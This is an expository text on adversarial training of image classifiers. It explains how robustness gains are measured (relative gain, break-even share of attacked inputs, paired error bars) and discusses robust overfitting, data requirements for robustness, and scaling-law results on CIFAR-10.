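On CIFAR-10, raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 added 4.9 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. TRADES with β = 6 beat PGD training on both measures, so some of the loss of clean accuracy in PGD training was avoidable. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving accuracy under attack.

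The effect of β also depends on the size of the network. In a small MNIST network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and robust accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a larger network, the same change left clean accuracy at 99.6% and raised robust accuracy from 98.1% to 98.7%. A developer therefore has to try several values of β, measure both accuracies, and decide how much clean accuracy to give up for a gain in robustness.

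### When clean accuracy rises

Bond and Lingg found no overall loss on clean images. They trained on 3,082 road images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested on 363. The symmetric best dice score measures how well the network separates individual lane lines, on a scale from 0 to 1. On clean images it was 0.82 after standard training, 0.84 after one-step adversarial training, and 0.85 with the TRADES term added. The F-measure, which measures how well the network finds lane pixels, was 0.59, 0.58 and 0.59 in the same order. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the F-measure was 0.00, 0.49 and 0.48.

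The result is notable because every training image was perturbed, even in the clean term of the TRADES loss. But the gains are small for a test set of 363 images, and the paper reports only the best model from each method. The network was also large for so little data, and Bond and Lingg think adversarial training served as data augmentation. This agrees with the gains on MNIST and with Kurakin and colleagues' account of regularisation. Bond and Lingg's images used a scale from −1 to 1, so if they applied the budget on that scale, it equals only 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

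The effect on clean accuracy can also depend on the type of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Photographs of the same object often differ in angle and position anyway, so learning to ignore these changes probably helps on clean images too.

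Another way to raise clean accuracy on large data sets is to use some separate parameters for clean and perturbed images. *AdvProp*, a 2019 method, does this with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using each batch's mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Its developers argued that perturbed images distort the mean and spread used for clean ones, so they gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers.

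Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They found that clean and perturbed images could share batch averages as long as each had its own learned scale and offset. When the two shared everything, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training, even with normalisation layers that use no batch averages. The two kinds of image therefore need some separate learned parameters.

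Rebuffi and colleagues raised clean accuracy above that of standard training by duplicating very few parameters. In a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, they duplicated only one learned vector of 768 numbers, which the network processes along with the image, so that clean and perturbed images each had their own. With the vector for clean images, accuracy on clean images was 83.56%, compared with 82.64% for standard training, and further tuning raised it to 83.76%. The gain depended on an effective training attack. With one-step attacks, clean accuracy was more than a percentage point below that of standard training, and the network had no robustness.

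The 83.56% clean accuracy applies when the network uses the vector for clean images, but the 49.87% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD applies when it uses the other vector. Someone running the network would therefore need to know in advance whether an image had been attacked. Rebuffi and colleagues also mixed the two vectors in chosen proportions, which removes this requirement but brings back the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

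## How the gain over a standard model is calculated

A comparison of a standard model with an adversarially trained one uses the clean and robust accuracy of each, written $C_s$ and $R_s$ for the standard model and $C_r$ and $R_r$ for the adversarially trained model. Researchers combine these four accuracies in different ways, so they can report the gain from the same experiment as 44 percentage points, 63%, 91% or 151%.

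Those four figures come from the main experiment by Kurakin and colleagues. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with half the images in every minibatch perturbed by one step towards the least likely label, then attacked the validation images in the same way. They repeated this with a deeper version of the network. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
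|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper network, standard | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network, adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Both standard networks do slightly better at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, which is a sign of a weak attack. The figures illustrate the formulas, but they are evidence of robustness only to one-step attacks.

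### Six measures

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | $R_r - R_s$ | How many more attacked inputs in every 100 does the new model get right? |
| Relative gain | $(R_r - R_s)/R_s$ | How large is the gain compared with the standard model's robust accuracy? |
| Relative reduction in error | $(R_r - R_s)/(1 - R_s)$ | What share of the errors under attack does training remove? |
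| Ratio of robust to clean accuracy | $R/C$ for each model | How much of its own clean accuracy does a model keep under attack? |
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | $(R_r - R_s)/(C_s - R_s)$ | How much of the damage from the attack does training undo? |
| Attack success rate | $1 - R$ for each model | How often does the attacker get a wrong answer? |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raises Inception v3's robust accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, an absolute gain of 44.4 points and a relative gain of 151% (44.4/29.5). The error rate under attack falls from 70.5% to 26.1%, a 63% reduction (44.4/70.5). The attack lowers the standard network's accuracy by 48.9 points, and adversarial training recovers 44.4 of them, or 91%. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy rises from 0.38 to 0.95.

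The attack success rate falls from 70.5% to 26.1% under the table's definition, which comes from *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021). This definition includes errors that the model would have made anyway, so an attack that changed nothing would "succeed" on 21.6% of images against the standard network. Other researchers count only inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean. If the attack never corrects an error, the success rate under that definition equals $1 - R/C$ and falls from 62% to 5%.

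The size of a gain also depends on how strictly the developer scores the answers. Kurakin and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable. At ε = 16, adversarial training raises top-5 accuracy from 57.2% to 91.4%. This is a relative gain of 60% and an 80% reduction in error, compared with 151% and 63% for top-1 accuracy.

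The choice of formula can change which of two networks seems to benefit more. Kurakin and colleagues write that the deeper network gains more robustness from adversarial training, but its absolute gain is smaller at every ε (42.8 points against 44.4 at ε = 16) because its standard version resisted the attack slightly better. It recovers a larger share of the lost accuracy at ε = 2 (93% against 90%), but at ε = 16 both networks recover 91%.

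Readers can also easily mistake a high final accuracy for a large gain. Chowdhury writes that adversarial training helped most obviously on simpler datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These two had the highest accuracies under attack after adversarial training, but they also had the highest before it. MNIST gained only 14.4 points, the least of his four datasets, and ImageNet gained the most, 23.3 points.

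### What the ratio can hide

Kurakin and colleagues used the ratio of robust to clean accuracy to compare versions of Inception v3 with between half and twice the usual number of filters. Clean accuracy rose with network size, so a rise in robust accuracy could have meant only that larger networks classify everything better. Dividing by clean accuracy adjusts for this. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose with size and came close to 1 under one-step attacks, but no network came close to 1 under iterative attacks.

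The ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy should never exceed 1, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. When training on FGSM caused label leaking, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% under FGSM, a ratio of 1.14. Pham and colleagues report a similar case on MNIST, with 95.00% on clean images and 96.25% under FGSM. They call this a valid outcome and attribute it to regularisation and the variety of perturbations in training. A simpler explanation is that the attack was too weak to lower accuracy. If they tested on 320 images, as their figures suggest, the difference is four images.

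A ratio of 1 can also come from a useless model. Five of the six CIFAR-10 networks that Pham and colleagues trained with a penalty on large gradients scored 9.38% with or without an attack, so their ratio was 1. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation can change the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A model that always gives the same answer would therefore score 100%.

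Pham and colleagues' main measure, the accuracy drop $C - R$, has the same weakness, and they calculate it in two ways. In most of their results, they subtract a network's accuracy under attack from its own clean accuracy. When they compare their methods with other defences on CIFAR-10, they subtract the accuracy under attack from the standard network's clean accuracy of 93.13% for every method except the one that penalises large weights. They list that method as keeping the full 93.13% under PGD, but their detailed results give it 87.81% on clean images and 87.50% under PGD. By the rule they applied to the other defences, its drop would be 5.63 points.

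The ratio at one budget may not represent the others. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) therefore averages accuracy over a range of budgets and divides by accuracy at the smallest one:

$$\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $f(\varepsilon)$ is the model's accuracy at budget ε. Joining Kurakin and colleagues' five measurements for Inception v3 with straight lines gives 0.40 for standard training and 0.96 for adversarial training. The result still depends on the attack, and a model with constant output still scores 1.

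### Regression errors and F1

A regression model predicts a number, so its error has units and no upper limit. The gain is the reduction in error. Suppose a standard model's house-price estimates are wrong by $10,000 on average, and by $50,000 under attack. After adversarial training, the average error is $12,000 on clean data and $20,000 under attack. The absolute gain under attack is $30,000, a 60% reduction in error. This is 75% of the $40,000 that the attack added to the standard model's error. To calculate an attack success rate, the developer first has to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack.

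The percentage also depends on the error measure. A drop in root-mean-square error from 50 to 20 is a 60% reduction. The mean squared error of the same predictions is the square of that figure, so it drops from 2,500 to 400, an 84% reduction.

The F1 score is common when one class matters more than the other. With TP true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

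The formulas for gain also work with F1, but a moderate F1 score may mean little. If half the inputs are positive, a model that labels every input positive has an F1 of 0.67 on the clean test set and under any attack.

F1 is also not an average over inputs, so the F1 on a combined test set can differ from the average of the clean and attacked F1 scores. Suppose a model has 45 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives on 100 clean inputs, and 10 true positives, no false positives and 40 false negatives on 100 attacked inputs. Its F1 is 0.90 on the clean inputs and 0.33 on the attacked ones, which average 0.62, but its F1 on all 200 inputs is 0.69.

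### When the standard model starts near zero

Relative gain becomes misleading when the standard model gets almost nothing right under attack. The table applies the same formulas to three comparisons on ImageNet. In the second, Kurakin and colleagues tested their Inception v3 networks at ε = 16 with the iterative attack towards the least likely label. In the third, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*) trained a ResNet-50 with PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 3 (on the 0–1 scale) and tested it with 20-step PGD. Increasing the attack to 100 steps made little difference.

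| | Kurakin, one-step attack | Kurakin, iterative attack | Engstrom, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.4% to 77.6% | 78.3% to 77.4% | 76.13% to 57.90% |
| Robust accuracy | 29.5% to 73.9% | 0.7% to 1.5% | 0.13% to 35.16% |
| Absolute gain | 44.4 points | 0.8 points | 35.0 points |
| Relative gain | 151% | 114% | about 27,000% |
| Reduction in error | 63% | 0.8% | 35% |
| Ratio of robust to clean | 0.38 to 0.95 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.61 |
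| Lost accuracy recovered | 91% | 1% | 46% |

Under the iterative attack, accuracy rises from 0.7% to 1.5%. This relative gain of 114% is only slightly smaller than the one in the first column, but the network still misclassifies 98.5% of the images. Rounding alone makes the relative gain uncertain, since accuracies that round to these figures could give any value from 93% to 138%.

The robust ResNet-50's gain is substantial, but 27,000% describes it poorly. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a standard VGG16, an older type of network, which scored 0.35% under attack. Against that baseline, the relative gain falls to about 9,900%, while the absolute gain changes only from 35.0 to 34.8 points. If the standard model scores exactly 0%, as it may under AutoAttack, the relative gain is undefined.

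The share of lost accuracy recovered becomes unstable, and can exceed 100%, when the attack does little damage. If a weak attack lowers a standard model's accuracy from 80% to 79%, and the new model scores 80.5% under the same attack, the share recovered is 150%. Absolute gain has no denominator, so it avoids both problems, but readers also need the two accuracies, because a gain of 35 points from 0% is a different achievement from the same gain from 60%.

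Any comparison with a standard model also depends on how much the attack harms that model. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) reports a "robustness gain" of about 17 under DeepFool, a white-box attack. The gain was generally lower under attacks that use only the model's decisions, and it rose as the attacker made more queries. The paper concludes that adversarial training helps less in more practical attack scenarios. That may be right, but the gain can also be smaller because a weaker attack does less harm to the standard model, even if the adversarially trained model is no easier to fool.

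### The break-even share of attacked inputs

None of the six measures shows whether a gain under attack is worth a loss on clean inputs. That depends partly on how many inputs attackers perturb. Samsinger and colleagues object that most research assumes either all inputs or none. They calculate accuracy on a mixture, in which a share $q$ of inputs is attacked:

$$A(q) = (1-q)\,C + q\,R.$$

Let $c = C_s - C_r$ be the clean accuracy lost and $g = R_r - R_s$ the robust accuracy gained. The adversarially trained model's advantage on the mixture is

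$$A_r(q) - A_s(q) = q\,g - (1-q)\,c.$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share

$$q^* = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The standard model makes fewer errors below $q^*$, and the adversarially trained model makes fewer above it. If adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy, $q^*$ is zero or negative and any gain in robust accuracy is worthwhile. The derivation applies to scores that are averages over inputs, such as accuracy and mean squared error, but not to F1.

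For Kurakin and colleagues' network under the one-step attack, $c$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 44.4, so the break-even share is 0.8/45.2, or about 2%. Under the iterative attack, it is 0.9/1.7, or 53%. Under BIM, adversarial training lowered both accuracies, so the standard network is better at any share. Clean accuracy hardly differs between these cases, so the choice of test attack alone can determine whether adversarial training is almost always worthwhile or never worthwhile.

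For Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, $c$ is 18.2 and $g$ is 35.0, so the break-even share is 34%. If attackers perturbed only 1% of inputs, the standard network would be right 75.4% of the time and the robust one 57.7%, so the robust network would make about 177,000 more errors per million inputs. Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even share at about 17% for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

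### Attackers who choose when to attack

The break-even calculation treats the share of attacked inputs as fixed, but attackers choose it, and their choice may depend on the model. Samsinger and colleagues describe this as a game. The attacker controls at most some share of the inputs and attacks only if it pays. If a success brings a reward $v$, each attempt costs $k$ and each failure costs a further $f$, then attacking pays when

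$$\text{attack success rate} > \frac{k+f}{v+f}.$$

If attempts require few resources and failures go unpunished, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the attacker perturbs every input within reach. The developer's choice then depends on what share of all inputs the attacker can reach. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that this share may be as low as 1%, in which case a developer who wants the highest average accuracy would keep the standard model even under constant attack. They acknowledge that in practice neither side knows the share.

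If attacks are expensive, a robust model can deter them. Suppose an attempt costs 80% of the reward for success, and failure carries no further penalty. Attacking is then profitable only if more than 80% of attempts succeed. Attacks succeed 99.9% of the time against the standard ResNet-50 and 64.8% of the time against the robust one, so an attacker who knows which model is in use would attack only the standard one. The robust model's accuracy would stay at 57.9%, while the standard model's would fall from 76.1% by 0.76 percentage points for every 1% of inputs the attacker controls. Deterrence therefore lowers the break-even share, at which the two models are equally accurate, from 34% to 24% of inputs.

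In Samsinger and colleagues' version, both sides choose at the same time. With the same costs, neither side can settle on one choice if the attacker controls more than 34% of inputs. At equilibrium, the developer then uses the standard model with 43% probability, and the attacker perturbs 34% of all inputs.

Attackers are also likely to perturb the inputs where an error does the most harm. If an error on an attacked input does $w$ times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the break-even share becomes $c/(c + wg)$. With $w$ = 100, it falls from 34% to 0.5% for the ResNet-50. Samsinger and colleagues assume that both kinds of error do equal harm, although they acknowledge that errors under attack may do more.

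The case for the robust model is weaker when an attacker can try more than once. An attacker who can try three different images and needs only one to fool the ResNet-50 would succeed about 96% of the time if the attempts were independent. Average accuracy on a mixture of inputs is a suitable measure for a service where every error does about the same harm, but a poor one where a single successful attack can do serious damage.

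### How precise the gain is

A test set is a sample, so another set of images would give a slightly different accuracy. The statistical methods are the same for any test with item-by-item scores, including the language-model tests discussed by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent inputs, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}.$$

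Near 50% accuracy, this gives about ±1 point for 10,000 test inputs and ±3 points for 1,000. The formula applies only to scores of 0 or 1. If inputs can earn fractional scores, the developer calculates the standard error from the observed variance of the scores. Miller points out that using $p(1-p)$ instead tends to make the interval too wide. For an F1 calculated over a whole test set, the developer can resample the inputs many times and measure how much the F1 varies.

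The simplest standard error for the difference between two models is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_s^2 + \text{SE}_r^2}$. With 50,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues' gain under the one-step attack is 44.4 ± 0.6 points, and the loss of clean accuracy is 0.8 ± 0.5 points. The gain is far larger than its uncertainty, but the uncertainty in the clean loss alone means the break-even share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%. The gain under the iterative attack, 0.8 ± 0.1 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance but is too small to offer useful protection.

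### Comparing the models image by image

The simple formula ignores the fact that both models usually face the same images. A paired comparison takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models' scores on each image, which is +1, 0 or −1, and calculates

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, add very little to the sum.

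Suppose a standard model gets 500 of 1,000 attacked images right and the new model gets 530. The unpaired interval for the gain is 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero. If the new model corrected 50 of the standard model's errors and introduced 20 of its own, the paired interval is 3.0 ± 1.6, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 230 and introduced 200, the paired interval is 3.0 ± 4.1, hardly narrower than the unpaired one. The developer therefore needs each model's result on each image, not just the two accuracies. Pairing also works when the developer attacks each model separately, because the perturbed images can be matched by their clean originals.

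*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it adds precision with no drawback. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to compare more than two models on the same inputs. With only two models, this gives the same result as the paired test.

These formulas assume that the test inputs are independent. A developer who attacks 1,000 images with FGSM, BIM and PGD has 3,000 perturbed inputs but only 1,000 independent images. If a model's answers agree across the three versions of every image, the correct interval is √3 (about 1.7) times as wide as the formula gives for 3,000 inputs. Miller corrects for this by adding the covariance between scores in the same group. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the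 standard error.

### Differences between training runs

Intervals based on test images apply only to the two trained models being compared, and don't measure how much the gain would change if the developer retrained both from different random weights. This variation can be much larger than the sampling error. Wong and colleagues trained one setup ten times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points.

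*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports this kind of spread. It splits 30,000 CT images into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and gives the average attack success rate with its standard error. Related images go into the same part, so no model trains on near copies of its test images. The five training sets overlap heavily, so the results may vary less than they would with entirely new data.

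The average of five runs is only a rough estimate. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√5, or 0.67 points. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, not 1.96, so the interval is ±1.9 points. Pham and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 for all their experiments, which makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much they vary.

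### A fair standard model

The gain is evidence for adversarial training only if the two models are otherwise comparable. If the adversarially trained network is larger, its size can hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' deeper network by 0.6 points, from 78.7% to 78.1%. Compared with the smaller standard network, which scored 78.4%, the loss would appear to be only 0.3 points.

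If the two models are trained with different settings, the effect of that difference becomes part of the measured gain. For example, Kurakin and colleagues found that turning off dropout or label smoothing, two common ways to limit overfitting, lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 1.5 points. Differences in data augmentation, such as random cropping, or in the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep also affect the measured gain.

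Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet comparison isn't strictly matched, because they took the standard ResNet-50 ready-made from the PyTorch library. A different training recipe could hardly explain the 35-point robust gain, but it could account for some of the 18-point clean loss, and so some of the 34% break-even share. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained both networks themselves for 110 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.0% to 92.4% and raised robust accuracy from 4.7% to 81.9%, for a break-even share of 7%. The easier task, with nine broad classes instead of 1,000, probably explains most of the difference from 34%.

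Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training for the same number of epochs, because it also has to run the attack. A developer can match this computation by training the standard model for longer or making it larger, as long as the extra training doesn't cause overfitting. This makes little difference to the robust accuracy comparison if the standard model's robust accuracy stays near zero, but it may raise the standard model's clean accuracy and show that adversarial training loses more clean accuracy than it first appeared to.

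A control model trained on images with random noise shows whether the direction of the adversarial perturbations matters, or whether any variation in the training images would have helped. Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on each type of perturbation and tested them with FGSM at ε = 16.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 36.7% |
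| Clean, and every pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Clean, and random normal noise | 76.6% | 31.8% |
| Clean, and one step towards the least likely label | 76.3% | 72.2% |

Training on noise lowered accuracy under attack by four to five points, so the 35.5-point gain over the standard network does not come from variety in the images alone. With 50,000 test images, these differences are much larger than sampling error, though each appears to come from a single training run.

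### What a report of gain must state

- the clean and robust accuracy of both models, whatever formula the report uses for the gain
- the test attack, with its norm, budget, steps and restarts, and the model whose gradients it used
- the formula for the gain, including its denominator
- the number of test inputs, the rule for including them, and a paired margin of error
- the number of training runs and the spread between them
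- the architecture, computation, augmentation and checkpoint rule for each model, and the result of a random-noise control
- for any claim about overall benefit, the assumed share of attacked inputs and the relative cost of an error on them

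## Whether the gain holds for new inputs and other attacks

Even when measured carefully, robust accuracy describes only one test set under one attack. The case for adversarial training also depends on robustness carrying over to new inputs and other attacks.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on new images can fall if adversarial training runs too long. In standard training, accuracy on new images keeps improving or at least does not fall, so developers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training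 images kept rising. They call this *robust overfitting*.

The same thing happened on every data set tested. The table compares the checkpoint that had the best robust accuracy with the final one.

| Data and budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
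| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the first four rows, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls, so a developer who tested only on clean data would miss the drop. The ImageNet result is less certain because Rice and colleagues got it by continuing to train a released model, and the model's robust accuracy fluctuated by about nine points over the last epochs.

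A network with robust overfitting still resists PGD on its training images, unlike one with catastrophic overfitting, so only attacks on held-out images reveal the problem.

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the checkpoint that classifies them most accurately. With 1,000 images set aside, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Other remedies gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training, with 44.8% for weight decay, 50.9% for mixup (training on blends of two images), and 51.2% for cutout (hiding a patch of each image). Larger networks had higher robust accuracy throughout but still lost a good deal of it by the end.

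Early stopping also affects some earlier comparisons between training methods. TRADES appeared to be a clear advance on PGD training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD training stopped early reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack. Comparing an early-stopped TRADES model with a fully trained PGD model would therefore make a gain from early stopping look like a gain from TRADES.

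In Rice and colleagues' experiments, smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, though a short run could end near its best point. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, use such a short run to adversarially train a standard model, with a learning rate that starts low, rises to a peak and then drops quickly. They report better robustness than full PGD training with an eighth to a tenth of the computation. Their claim that resistance to PGD guarantees resistance to every other gradient-based attack is too strong, since AutoAttack regularly lowers accuracy further. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another training method, BETA, whose best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 perform about equally well.

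Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a large enough network can fit the perturbed training data closely and still be robust on new inputs, provided that the classes are well separated, the data are good and the perturbation budget is not too large. They constructed these networks by hand, so the proof does not show whether training would find one. They also concluded that some gap in robust performance between training inputs and new ones is inevitable.

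### Why robustness needs more data

One explanation for the gap is that a training set large enough for clean accuracy may be too small for robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple kind of data with two classes. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. Their averages are $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other, and each number carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

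$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad y \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

Suppose $d$ = 10,000, the averages are +1 or −1, and σ = 5. A learner sees one labelled example and uses its numbers, multiplied by the label, as the weights of a linear classifier. The weights are very noisy, but the noise mostly cancels in a sum of 10,000 terms, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new clean inputs correctly.

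An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 10,000 when the weights are the true averages, but about 40,700 when they come from one example, because noise in the weights does not cancel when their absolute values are added. With the one-example weights, an attack with ε = 0.3 lowers the typical clean score of 10,000 by about 12,200, so accuracy falls to about 20%. Averaging four labelled examples halves the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under the same attack to over 99%.

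In higher dimensions the difference grows. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise increase in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly as

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, no learning algorithm of any kind does much better than 50% under attack. A better training method can't remove this limit, because the examples do not contain enough information.

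CIFAR-10 shows a gap that fits the theory, although real images are not Gaussian. A wide network trained with PGD scored 47% under attack on test images, about 50 points below its score on training images. On MNIST, the gap was small and robust accuracy was around 90%. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easier because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. They proved that, for data made only of +1 and −1, a linear classifier still needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 does not. Adding such a threshold to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had learned such thresholds by itself.

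The extra data need not all have labels. An attack can only produce an error if the model misclassifies the clean input or changes its answer when the input changes, so

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{share of inputs whose answer an attack can change}.$$

If the two terms are 10% and 30%, robust error is at most 40%. Measuring the second term requires no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a similar decomposition to lower the second term with unlabelled images, and report better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard model, their best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without them. The 59.8% figure may be slightly too high, because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs and they used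 the test set to choose the best checkpoint.

### Synthetic images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but image generators can produce as many similar ones as a developer can afford. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used such images to study how robustness depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the data. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings. They used ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss at ε = 8/255, and fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the form

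$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$. According to the formula, $N$ and $D$ should increase at about the same rate when the images are good.

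This advice held up when they trained new networks. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 71.6%. With more computation, their best network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network reached 44.0% under AutoAttack and 87.3% on clean images. More data and computation have therefore raised robust accuracy by about 30 points at the same perturbation budget without lowering clean accuracy.

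The same formula predicts slow progress from further scaling. Even with unlimited perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 modern graphics processors 3,000 years. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends about a billion times beyond it, and it assumes the same type of network and the same training method. The prediction is good evidence that gaining robustness by scaling this method takes a very large amount of computation, but weak evidence about exactly where accuracy would level off.

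### Attacks that also fool people

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave an image's correct label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added visible features of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

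If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full perturbed test set would be 90.5%. That is close to the predicted limit for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for the prediction. But if people missed 5% of those images, their accuracy would be 86.8%. Three people from one research team are also too few to establish whether human accuracy matches the predicted limit.

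Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from a perturbation budget that is too large for some small images, and the rest comes from real mistakes by the network. Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack. Attacks on a standard network tend to add what looks like noise, whereas attacks on a very robust one have to change what the image shows.

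### The best published results

The 73.7% on CIFAR-10 was a record when it appeared in 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a survey of the RobustBench ranking, counts 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the newest from 2024. Either progress on this benchmark has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

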